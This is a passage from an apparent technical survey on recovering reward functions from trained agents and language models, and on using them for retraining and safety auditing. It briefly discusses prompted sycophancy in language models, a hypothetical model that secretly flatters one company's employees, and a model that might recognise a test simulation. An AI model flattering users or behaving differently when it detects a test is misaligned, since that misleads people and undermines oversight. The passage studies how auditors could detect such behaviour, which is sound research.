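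Writing a reward as a program can also make it easier to examine. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) does this using demonstrations of expert behaviour. A language model reads the demonstrations and writes several reward functions in Python. The method tests how well each program separates the expert's states from other states, then gives the language model the better programs, along with the cases they got wrong, and asks for improved versions. It repeats this many times and keeps the best programs. The paper doesn't apply the method to a language model's own policy.

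In BabyAI, a set of simple grid tasks with instructions, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough to produce programs that separated the held-out states perfectly. An agent that Sapora and colleagues trained on a single program covering many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on the true reward. On a task the researchers invented so that the language model couldn't have seen it before, the rates were 35% and 79%, respectively. The method also had trouble with a simulated humanoid, probably because language models are bad at interpreting long lists of joint positions. Sapora and colleagues expect code to work poorly on raw images for a similar reason.

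When two rewards fit the same behaviour, a reward written as a program lets a reader see which one it describes, such as whether it refers to the coin or to the wall in CoinRun. But the language model that writes the program is biased towards what tasks are usually for. If it were shown an agent that always runs to a coin at the end of a level, it would probably write a reward for reaching the coin. That program would be easy to read and would fit every demonstration, but it would incorrectly predict where the agent goes when somebody moves the coin.

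## When a recovered reward helps to train new policies

Ng and Russell justified recovering rewards by claiming that a reward function, rather than a policy, is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task, and later researchers often repeat this claim. For a robot in a corridor of a thousand cells, the reward "1 for the charger, 0 elsewhere" fits on one line, while a policy needs an action for every cell. If somebody rewires the robot so that left and right swap, the old policy drives it into the wall, but a planner that has the reward can still find the charger.

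That claim is about the reward that defines the task, and a recovered reward may be a different function. The log-ratio reward isn't succinct, and the action-based reward in the two-state example stopped working once the actions were swapped. For someone who already has the policy, the practical test is whether training on a recovered reward produces a better policy than copying the old one does.

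### Estimating a reward or copying the expert

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked exactly this, first in theory and then in simulation. Their copying method treats imitation as classification. It looks at the states the expert visited and learns to predict the expert's action in each. If it mispredicts a share ε of the expert's actions, and the demonstrations cover states as often as the expert visits them in the long run, the copy loses at most

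2ε × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

compared with the expert, whatever the expert's real reward is. The squared term reflects how one wrong action can lead to a long run of poor states.

For IRL, they used an existing bound for SCIRL, an algorithm that fits a reward with a similar classifier. That bound includes the same kind of classification error plus an error from estimating the expert's long-run feature totals, and it multiplies both by a constant that may be well above 1. Piot and colleagues concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

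The theory is even less favourable to IRL than this suggests, because only the copying bound limits the loss under the expert's real reward. The SCIRL bound limits how far the expert falls short of the best policy under the *recovered* reward, and an all-zero reward would make that shortfall zero. But the copying bound is loose too. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200, and the bound reaches 200 when the copy gets just 1% of actions wrong.

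The simulations gave a different answer. Piot and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, computed an optimal expert for each, and gave the learners a single recording of 50 to 500 steps. They compared the classifier with SCIRL and with another IRL method, relative entropy IRL, which also received some recordings of random behaviour. The result depended on the kind of reward the expert was maximising:

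- **A random reward for every state and action.** The classifier did better than both IRL methods as the recordings grew longer.
- **A sparse reward**, with at most one state-action pair in 50 paying anything. The IRL methods improved, and the classifier had trouble when it had little data.
- **A reward that depends only on the state.** The IRL methods beat the classifier.

Piot and colleagues explain this by how much an agent can learn from the immediate reward about what to do. If every action brings an immediate reward, an agent that takes the wrong one soon gets another chance, and looking far ahead matters little. If rewards are rare, one wrong action can take the agent off the only path to them. IRL also has less to learn when rewards are rare, because the reward has a simpler structure. Piot and colleagues say this is an interpretation that they have not proved.

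Their next experiment is closer to reward extraction. They changed the transition probabilities 50 times in each environment, keeping the set of possible next states the same, and added a perfect copy of the original expert to the comparison. Anyone who holds a trained policy already has such a copy, and no method that only imitates can beat it. When every action had its own reward, the perfect copy still did nearly as well as a new expert, and classification remained the better choice. The IRL methods overtook the perfect copy with sparse rewards once they had enough data, and needed less data to do so with state-only rewards.

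Two features of the design favour IRL. The researchers optimised each recovered reward with full knowledge of the new transition probabilities, which the classifier never used. The new probabilities also allowed no transition that was impossible in the original environment, so the recovered rewards were never tested on one.

### The same task in the same environment

When neither the task nor the environment changes, the alternative to recovering a reward is *distillation*, training a new model to reproduce the old one's outputs. With access to a language model's probabilities, one can train the new model to match its whole distribution over the next word fragment, which carries much more information than a sample of its text.

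The usual argument for IRL here is that copies suffer from *compounding errors*. A copy makes a small mistake, reaches a state that the expert never visited, and makes a larger mistake there because it has no data for that state. A policy trained by reinforcement learning practises in the states it reaches, so it can learn to recover. This is a good reason to prefer IRL when the expert is a human driver who supplied fifty recordings and is no longer available. The argument is weak when the expert is a trained model, because one can run the copy, collect the states it reaches, and query the original for its actions in those states, without needing a reward function.

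Experiments on simulated robots also show little benefit from having a reward in this case. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) compared its method, AIRL, with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. At that point the classifier gives every action a score of 0.5, which is useless as a reward. With 50 demonstrations per task, a four-legged "ant" scored 1,359 with GAIL and 1,239 with AIRL, compared with 1,538 for the expert. A running robot scored 1,643 with GAIL and 1,840 with AIRL, compared with 1,811 for the expert. Fu and colleagues call the difference between the methods negligible. For language models, retraining on extracted rewards roughly matched the original models in experiments by Joselowitz and colleagues and by Beigi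 and colleagues, but in Beigi and colleagues' experiments DPO did slightly better without a reward network.

A reward could still help if the new model is too small to copy everything the original does. Distillation penalises a departure from the original by how much the probabilities differ, regardless of how much harm it does. A reward that was accurate about consequences would show which mistakes do the least harm. But a log-ratio reward is built from the same probabilities that distillation uses.

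### When the environment changes

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL for changed dynamics, where a copy of the policy may be useless. Like GAIL, AIRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The classifier has a special form, so that one can read a reward from it:

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a|s) ),

where D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking it, and f is a function that the classifier learns. When training has succeeded, the learner acts like the expert and D is one half everywhere, so exp(f) must equal π(a|s). If f can be any function of state and action, it therefore ends up as the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

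That function is a valid reward in the original environment, but it rewards the expert's actions whatever they lead to. In the two-state example it is the preference for the action "go". To remove this dependence, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The reward g can depend only on the current state. The rest of the learned function is a shaping term, built from a second function h, that accounts for the value of the state an action leads to. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g provably equals the true reward and h equals the true values, each up to a constant. In the two-state example, g would reward being in B, whatever the actions are called. After training, one discards h and optimises g in the new environment.

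Fu and colleagues tried this in two changed environments. In a small maze, they moved the wall so that the agent had to go round the other side. In the second, they trained an ant to run forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Higher scores are better:

| What moved to the new environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| A policy trained with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
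| AIRL reward on states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

With either the copied policy or the action-based reward, the maze agent took its old route, which the wall now blocked. The state-only reward worked nearly as well as the true one. In the ant task, the damaged ant used the state-only reward to learn to turn round and crawl on its two remaining legs, though it scored less than half of what was possible with the true reward. These are clear successes for a recovered reward that copying could not have achieved.

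The restriction to state-only rewards is a drawback because many tasks have rewards that depend on actions, such as a penalty for effort. When Fu and colleagues used the state-only version for plain imitation, the running robot's score fell from 1,840 to 892. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps a reward that depends on both state and action and adds a shaping term based on *empowerment*, which is roughly how much the agent's actions influence where it goes next. This settles the ambiguity by choosing a potential, but the choice may be wrong, because a state with many options isn't always valuable, and we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it is right.

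### How firm are AIRL's guarantees?

In their main theorem, Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that fits the behaviour will transfer to all other dynamics. The theorem requires the states to be *linked*. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. An environment that alternates between day and night states does not meet this condition, since no state can lead to both a day state and a night state in one step.

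The condition is too weak when transitions are random. Suppose every action sends the corridor robot to a cell chosen at random. All three cells are linked, because the robot can reach any of them from anywhere. But its actions make no difference, so it picks them at random whatever the cells are worth, and every state-only reward fits its behaviour. Most of those rewards would fail as soon as the actions had different effects. The proof works for deterministic moves, where two actions only need to lead to different places. With random moves, the actions must also differ enough in their transition probabilities, a requirement captured by the more exact condition of Cao and colleagues.

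According to a second theorem in the paper, a reward must depend only on the state to transfer to all dynamics. This is too strong, because adding potential shaping to such a reward makes it depend on the next state too, but doesn't change the best policy in any environment. Restricting the reward to states is still a practical way to make it transfer, because it removes the need to guess scores for unseen transitions.

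The guarantees also assume that training reaches the optimum. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the AIRL rewards, including a state-only one, failed to train new policies even with the wall in its original position, although Fu and colleagues had succeeded in a similar task. AIRL can transfer a goal to new dynamics, but a sensible first check is whether the reward can train a new policy in the original ones.

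### New starting points and goals

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes such failures to how maximum entropy methods learn. These methods raise the reward on states the expert visited and lower it elsewhere, so the resulting reward describes the expert's paths well but gives almost no guidance to an agent that starts somewhere else.

BC-IRL adjusts the reward according to the policy it produces. Each round has three steps:

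1. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. Measure how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states.
3. Calculate how a small change to the reward would have changed that update, and change the reward in the direction that brings the policy closer to the expert.

Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to be useful in states that no demonstration covers.

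Szot and colleagues compared AIRL and BC-IRL on a simple task in which an agent had to move to the centre of a plane, using four demonstrations. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the four demonstrated paths, while BC-IRL learned one that rose towards the centre from every side. They then used each reward to train new policies from starting points that the demonstrations had not covered. The policies finished at a squared distance from the goal of 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's. Part of this difference was due to slower learning with AIRL's reward. With three times as much training, the policy that used it found the centre of the X and reached 0.08.

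In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. The targets in all 100 demonstrations were inside a 20-centimetre cube, and the researchers then enlarged the cube. The table gives success rates.

| Sides of the new cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | BC-IRL's old policy | AIRL's old policy | Direct copy of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 86% |
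| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 35% |

Szot and colleagues conclude that transferring the reward typically works better than transferring the policy. Most results in the table support this, but in the largest cube AIRL's reward did slightly worse than its policy. A reward that fits only the demonstrated region can be less useful than the policy learned with it.

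The new policies had also practised in the larger cube, while the old ones had to act there without further training. The comparison is fair if the expert is no longer available, because a reward is what makes that practice possible. The result matters less for reward extraction if the expert is still available as a working model, since one can run it with targets throughout the larger cube and copy what it does. A recovered reward then has an advantage only where the model itself fails, and there the reward must be accurate even though the model gave no good examples. The physics of the arm also stayed the same throughout, so these results don't show whether a recovered reward helps when the dynamics change.

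### Doing better than the expert

A policy trained on a recovered reward can outperform the original model, while a copy can at best match it. This can happen if the model failed to fully maximise its own reward and the extraction method treated the shortfall as error. The entropy-regularised agent in the two-state example goes to B only 61% of the time. If the method treats the other 39% as noise, it recovers a reward for being in B, and a planner that maximises this reward goes there at once.

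If the method mistakes an error for a preference, optimising the recovered reward makes the error worse. Alice procrastinated, but she wrote her paper on the ninth day. If we conclude from her delay that she doesn't care about the paper, and then plan perfectly for her on that basis, she will never write it.

The same thing can happen with a log-ratio reward. In the earlier example with three responses, training had made C more likely and A less likely. Retraining the base model on the log-ratio reward with a weaker KL penalty than the original one pushes it further in the same direction:

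| KL penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original training | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Half as strong | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| One third as strong | 1% | 9% | 90% |

If C really is the best response and training stopped too soon, the new model is better than the one it came from. If the original reward model favoured C only because it was long, and people prefer B, the new model is worse, even though its score under the recovered reward keeps rising. Only evidence from outside the reward, such as fresh human judgements, can distinguish these cases. The extrapolation also doesn't need a separate reward network. Anyone with both models' probabilities can calculate the last two rows directly by raising the ratio of the probabilities to the second or third power.

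These experiments give little evidence that policies trained on recovered rewards outperform experts. AIRL's running robot beat its expert by under 2%, which is too little to count. Results with language models are more substantial, but the rewards there come from human preferences, not from a trained policy.

### Why a detour through a reward can help a language model

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes text generation as a decision process with the reward missing. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next word fragment, or *token*. The transition adds the token to the text, so it is known and deterministic.

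AIRL's case for recovering a reward is therefore weak for plain text, because nobody changes the rule that each new token is added to the end of the text. AIRL also relies on the reward depending only on states, which gives no protection here. A state contains the whole text, including the latest token, so such a reward can still score every action. The states also aren't all linked, as AIRL requires, because each text has just one predecessor. Changed dynamics matter again when a model uses tools, such as a web browser or a file system, whose responses can change.

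A more general objection applies to any reward learned from data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states it using the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data can lose information about their source but can't add any. A reward model is a processed version of the preference data, and the text the policy later generates for it to score contains no new human judgements. Training the policy directly on the preferences, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well as training it with the reward model.

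Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the functions that sum some policy's log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. Each candidate reward then corresponds to one candidate policy. The reward that best fits the preferences corresponds to the policy that best fits them, and reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus recovers that policy from the reward. With perfect optimisation, learning a reward and then training a policy on it therefore gives the same result as fitting the policy directly to the preferences, whatever the data.

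In practice, training a policy with a learned reward model can work better than fitting it to preferences directly. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise online posts. Starting from the same checkpoint, they fitted a policy with DPO and a reward model to the same human preferences. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those pairs, again with DPO. This second stage used no new human judgements, yet the resulting policy had a higher win rate with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when they varied the amount of preference data. They also cite several groups, including Wulfmeier and others (2024), that found similar gains using demonstrations instead of preferences, with interactive training beating ordinary next-token prediction.

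Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. In their maze example, a few routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall are enough to learn what counts as success, but learning a policy requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. A neural network tends to find simple functions first, so from limited data it can learn a good reward sooner than a good policy. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well on that reward. Learning the reward first narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, which helps if the true reward is simple, though it adds no information to the data.

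Swamy and colleagues tested several rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage hardly improved the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. The second stage still helped when all the preference data came from one narrow source, so a reward model's ability to use more varied data can't fully explain the benefit. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, as one would expect if judging is easy.

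They also tested tasks where the advantage should disappear. When summaries had only two words, which made writing nearly as easy as judging, the second stage improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. When the score was the overlap with a particular reference summary, a judge would have needed to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could have written it out. The second stage gave no improvement there, although further direct training still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit. Both results fit the explanation, but they come from small models and a single kind of task, and Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

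### What this means for an extracted reward

The reply to the information-theoretic objection depends on data being scarce. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited data, because enough examples would determine what to write in every situation and even a perfect judge would add nothing. Someone with a trained model can sample from it without limit, so this explanation predicts no gain from recovering a reward first if the aim is to reproduce that model.

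A recovered reward could help to train a policy that improves on the aligned model it came from. The developers trained that model on limited preferences, so it probably writes less well than those preferences would have allowed. A small reward network that compresses the difference between the aligned model and its base might recover the simple rule behind the preferences and leave out some of the model's mistakes. It might equally learn the mistakes, especially if they are consistent.

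The log-ratio itself doesn't offer this simplification. Swamy and colleagues point out that a sum of log-probabilities is better understood as a *Q-function* than as a reward. It scores each token by everything that is likely to follow, so learning it is as hard as learning to write. In their tests, reward models of this form predicted held-out preferences less accurately than models that gave the whole summary one score, and were worse at picking the best of many samples.

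Even so, one of their side results was that the win rate improved when they sampled many summaries from a DPO policy and kept the one that scored highest on a log-ratio reward of the same kind. A reward read from a policy therefore helped to select better outputs than the policy usually gives. An ordinary reward model trained on the preferences ranked the samples significantly better, so using the preference data directly is the better choice for anyone who still has them.

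### Rewards read from a model's own logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a powerful general reward model. This *endogenous reward*, as they call it, is attractive because it requires no human preferences and no second model.

The derivation starts from the *logits*, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, sets out the assumptions: the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations, and each token simply extends the text. Under these assumptions, training a model to predict the next token solves the same problem as a form of IRL, with the logits as the Q-function. Write Q(s, a) for the logit of token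 a after text s, and V(s) for the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all tokens. Without discounting, the reward for a token is the value of choosing it minus the value of the text that results:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′).

The log-probability of a token is Q(s, a) − V(s), so the reward is also

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

This is Cao and colleagues' formula again, with the values taken from the logits. Those values are partly arbitrary. If the only two possible next tokens have logits of 2 and 1, changing these to 12 and 11 leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises V by 10. The reward for the preceding token then falls by 10, and the rewards for the two tokens rise by 10. Both versions give the same next-token training loss, so training doesn't determine the reward for a single token. Over a whole response, the V terms cancel except at the two ends, and apart from those end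 terms the total reward is the log-probability of the response.

*LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the argument and concludes that pre-training builds a reward that characterises the logical consistency of the data. The algebra doesn't support that conclusion, because it would apply equally to a model trained on contradictory text, and the reward would then favour the most common contradictions. The conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the demonstrations are near-optimal. Carefully checked solutions might come close to satisfying that assumption, but text collected from the web does not.

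Training a model on its own endogenous reward with an entropy bonus of weight 1 changes nothing, because the best policy is the model itself. A smaller weight concentrates probability on the responses that were already most likely. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With a weight of one third, the share of correct answers rises to 77%. If the model starts at 40% correct instead, the share falls to 23%. The method can therefore raise average accuracy if the model's most common answer is usually correct, but it makes errors more frequent on questions where that answer is wrong.

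The survey classes the endogenous reward as reward shaping because it gives a signal at every token, not only at the end of a response. It could be used alongside a reward that checks the final answer and so supplies the outside evidence that log-probabilities lack. The survey also describes Q-RM, which trains a separate network on preference data to output a value for each token. Q-RM gives an equally detailed signal but requires collecting the preferences that the endogenous reward was meant to make unnecessary.

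## Whether a reward is useful when no new policy will be trained

A safety team that doesn't plan to train anything on a recovered reward may still use it to find out whether a model has picked up an unintended objective, why it behaves as it does, what it will do in a new situation, or how it differs from an earlier version. Russell also posed the inverse problem partly as a way to study humans and animals. For each of these purposes, there are competing methods that don't need a reward.

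| Purpose | What a recovered reward could offer | What one can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an unwanted objective | A function to search for surprisingly high scores | Question the model, test it on many prompts, inspect its internal activations |
| Explaining behaviour | A short account of what the behaviour achieves | Change one detail of a prompt at a time and see which changes matter |
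| Predicting behaviour in a new situation | The action that scores best there | Run the model in a simulation of the situation |
| Comparing two models | A difference in a few weights | Give both models the same prompts and compare the responses |
| Studying humans or animals | Weights for the costs and benefits they trade off | Ask people, or run choice experiments |

It is easy to read a trained model's choice probabilities or run copies of it in a thousand simulated environments, and a biologist can't do either with a bee. The alternatives to recovering a reward are therefore much stronger for a model than for a bee. A recovered reward adds no information about the model, but it can still make something about the model easier to find or understand.

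A recovered reward could also predict behaviour in situations that nobody can stage. For example, a company can't safely test what its model would do with real control of a power grid, and the model might recognise a simulation as a test. A prediction from the reward would be useful here, but for the same reasons nobody could check it in advance.

### Are rewards easier to understand than policies?

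Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that reward functions are often simpler than policies. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. They expect the gap in complexity to widen, because policies should become more complicated as agents become more capable, while human objectives should stay about as complex as they are now.

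To see whether inspecting a reward can teach us anything, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the true reward from an expert's play. This is easier than IRL because the networks saw the correct reward for every step. The researchers then used *saliency maps*, which show the parts of an input that most affect a network's output, and tested their guesses on handmade inputs.

In one task, an agent earned 1 for moving onto a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner of a grid. The network received an image from before each move and one from after it. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, so a correct calculation needs the first image to establish where the goal was. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a different rule, which was to output 0 if a goal is visible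 after the move and 1 if none is. Three artificial inputs supported the guess:

- With no goal anywhere, the output was close to 1, although the correct reward was 0.
- With two goals and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0, although the correct reward was 1.
- With many goals, it was strongly negative.

They then trained policies on this reward in a grid with goals in both corners, and these did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The network's output was now about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. But if the grid had also contained an object that removed all the goals, the reward would have encouraged the agent to go to it. Inspecting the reward therefore uncovered a flaw that testing the policies in either grid would have missed.

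A second experiment, with Atari games, showed a weakness of the method. In Seaquest, the score display affected the reward network more than any other part of the screen, because it changes as soon as the player earns a point. (In Breakout the display changes one step late, and the network relied on the ball instead.) Removing the Seaquest display made the network's output much noisier, yet policies trained on that output earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the display was present. The return of policies trained on the true reward fell by more, from 1,746 to 934. So the saliency map correctly showed what the network used, but not how much losing it would affect a policy. Michaud and colleagues explain that existing tools treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by a large constant changes the output a lot without changing the best policy, while swapping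 the scores of the two best states can change the policy completely.

A strange rule inside an extracted reward network may also be an error of the extraction method, because the network is only an estimate of what explains an existing model. Michaud and colleagues' networks, by contrast, had trained the policies, so a strange rule inside one was a real influence on behaviour. An auditor who found the "no visible goal" rule in an extracted reward would have to add an object that removes the goal and run the model to see what it did. The reward would have suggested this test, which is valuable if nobody would otherwise have thought of it.

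The argument about simplicity, like Ng and Russell's claim that rewards are succinct, is about an agent's actual goal. But an extracted reward network with tens of millions of weights may be as hard to interpret as the policy.

### Explaining an opaque reward

One option is to choose a reward that people can read, such as a program or a sum of labelled features. Researchers have also fitted decision trees to existing reward networks, but Michaud and colleagues warn that a simplified copy may leave out the flaw that researchers are looking for.

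Another option is to keep the network and explain it with examples. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) does this by showing the user pairs of short trajectories that start from the same state, with the average reward for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the user might guess that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the next lane.

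Their method searches automatically for informative pairs. It favours pairs that differ greatly in reward but little in behaviour, are short and plausible, start where the choice of action matters, and don't repeat earlier examples. Wehner and colleagues tested it on a reward that AIRL had learned in a simulated burning building, where the player rescues seven people and reduces the fire. In place of a human user, they trained a small neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 handwritten features such as the time spent using an item, and then had it predict the rewards of new trajectories.

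The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than about 36% of the variation. The search chose pairs that were much more informative than random ones. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons for the remaining error, including having too few examples and using features that left out relevant details. The reward itself was also noisy and often gave different scores to similar situations, which would be hard to explain with any method.

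The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations help people. Making the pairs shorter hardly helped the neural network, but it might help people more because they can consider only a few features at once. Wehner and colleagues also compared their pairs only with random pairs and pairs from a simpler search. An auditor would also want to know whether studying the reward is better than spending the same time watching what the policy does from the same starting states.

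### Measuring trade-offs between known values

Recovering a reward is easier when researchers already have a theory of what the agent might value. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a theory of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars, and must choose one of eight phrases to describe it. The probability of a phrase rises exponentially with

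ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression.

*Information* is the logarithm of the probability that the friend will infer the true rating, and *kindness* is the rating the friend will infer on average. *Impression* measures how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The number φ describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

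A made-up example with the first two terms shows how choices can reveal the weights. Suppose the cake deserves one star. After hearing "terrible", the friend gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing" the figures are 0.25 and 2.4, and for "good" they are 0.02 and 4.

| Weights on information and kindness | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
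| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.63 | −2.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.64 | 2.42 |

As a speaker gives kindness more weight, the best phrase changes from blunt to evasive to false. Someone who sees the speaker's choices for cakes of every quality can therefore estimate the weights. This is IRL with strong assumptions about the reward and the planner, which remove most of the ambiguity.

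In the original human study, by Yoon and others in 2020, participants were instructed to be informative, kind, or both. Those with both goals more often described a bad cake with phrases such as "not amazing". The estimated weights on information and kindness changed in line with the instructions. The same check is useful in any study of people or animals, because a weight that moves when the experimenter changes the corresponding goal probably measures something real.

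Murthy and colleagues ran the same check on language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released by 2025. Telling a model to be informative or to make someone feel good changed its weights in the expected directions, and the changes were larger than those the same instructions produced in people. Without such instructions, φ was about 0.2 higher in models that reasoned before answering than in those that did not.

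Murthy and colleagues also proposed a signature of sycophancy, in which a model has a high weight on appearing kind but low weights on information and on kindness itself. All three companies' models showed this pattern when prompted to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. The weights therefore respond to prompted sycophancy, but this result leaves open whether they would reveal sycophancy that developers had trained into a model by accident. Murthy and colleagues suggest testing the method on models trained to be sycophantic.

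The weights are also convenient for comparing models. Murthy and colleagues followed eight training runs, which combined two base models, two preference datasets and two training algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. A dataset that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than one that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions, but the base model had a larger and more lasting effect. Comparing thousands of raw responses could reveal the same differences, but they would be harder to summarise or put on the same scale as human data.

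How much these weights explain is less clear. On held-out responses, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are an easy baseline to beat. A tougher baseline that uses no theory of values would be a table of how often each model chose each phrase for each rating. The held-out responses also came from the same models, instructions and kinds of question as the rest, so the test didn't cover new situations. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of human politeness may leave out goals that matter for language models, and that it doesn't easily extend from eight fixed phrases to open-ended conversation.

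### When the difference appears only in rare situations

Without such a theory, many rewards fit the same behaviour, and the differences between them may matter only in situations that the data don't cover. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car whose training data contain pedestrians walking dogs but no dogs alone. The car always stops for them, but it might have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. It was meant to learn to stop for pedestrians or dogs. If it learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, it would run over a dog on its own.

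They suggest asking for an explanation of the reward in an ordinary situation. The explanation shows how much each feature, such as "pedestrian" or "dog", contributes to the score. If "dog" contributes almost nothing when a pedestrian is walking one, the car may not stop for a dog alone. The tester can therefore find a problem in a rare situation by examining a common one. When an explanation looks wrong, the tester compares it with an explanation of another reward that fits the data, and the method discards rewards that don't match the explanations the tester prefers.

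This worked well in small simulated tasks. In the dog task, policies trained on a reward learned without explanations had an average return of −4.19. Feedback on explanations raised it to −2.01, and the best possible return was −2.00. In a task where the training data contained no lava, the average return rose from −7.72 to −2.50, the best possible. Adding more of the same data was no substitute for this feedback, because the accuracy of the simpler rewards stopped improving after 128 trajectories.

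The form of the explanation matters too. Saliency maps that showed the size of each feature's effect, but not whether it was positive or negative, reduced the return in the dog task to −15.6. The tester could see that dogs mattered, but not whether the car should avoid them.

An auditor can't use the whole method, however. The tester's feedback moves the reward towards the intended one, which is right for someone designing a car, but someone auditing a finished car needs the behavioural reward. If the auditor kept rejecting rewards that gave no weight to dogs, the method would eventually return one that did, even if the car drove as though dogs didn't matter. The auditor should use the explanation only to suggest a test, then put a dog alone in front of the car in a simulator and see what the car does.

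The method also depends on the rare situation sharing features with common ones. Suppose a language model flatters employees of one company and treats everyone else normally. If one prompt in 10,000 comes from such an employee, a sample of 50,000 prompts contains about five of them. A reward network that ignored all five would lose at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If the sample contained none, the model would behave in that sample just like a model without the flaw, and no explanation of the reward could reveal the flaw.

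The best reply is that an auditor who can query the model can deliberately include unusual prompts when fitting the reward. But searching for prompts that trigger unwanted behaviour is already a behavioural test, and if it succeeds, the auditor has found the problem before fitting a reward. A reward would then be useful mainly for showing how far the problem extends, such as whether the model flatters all the company's employees or only its researchers.

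### Rewards as separate, editable objects

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reward that exists independently of any one policy. They argue that current methods mix safety goals into a model's weights, where people can't easily inspect or correct them, and that developers have to repeat the work for the next model. They call this "Alignment Waste". Developers would instead learn a reward from examples of expert behaviour without training a policy, store it, and improve it in cycles. Automated attackers would look for situations that the reward scores wrongly, human experts would review the most important errors, and further tests would check that each repair had not caused new problems.

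One use they propose involves no training. The stored reward could score a language model's possible responses at runtime and filter out the bad ones. They also expect a separate reward to help after an accident, by showing whether the reward was wrong or the agent had failed to optimise it.

The proposal appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, and its only demonstration is in a toy world, where an audit is used to find and repair one wrongly scored region. Malomgré and Simoens say that rewards built from stored examples are easy to edit but often generalise poorly when inputs are complex. Deep networks generalise better, but changing one part can damage others.

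Extracting the reward from a trained model weakens both of these uses. Editing an extracted reward doesn't change the model it came from, so someone must still retrain the model or filter its responses. An ordinary classifier trained on examples of bad responses could also do the filtering. The reward used in training would help to explain accidents, but a recovered reward may differ from it. In CoinRun, an investigator who had only a recovered reward for moving right might wrongly blame the game's designers. Comparing that reward with the game's code would reveal the mistake.

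### Using goals without relying on them

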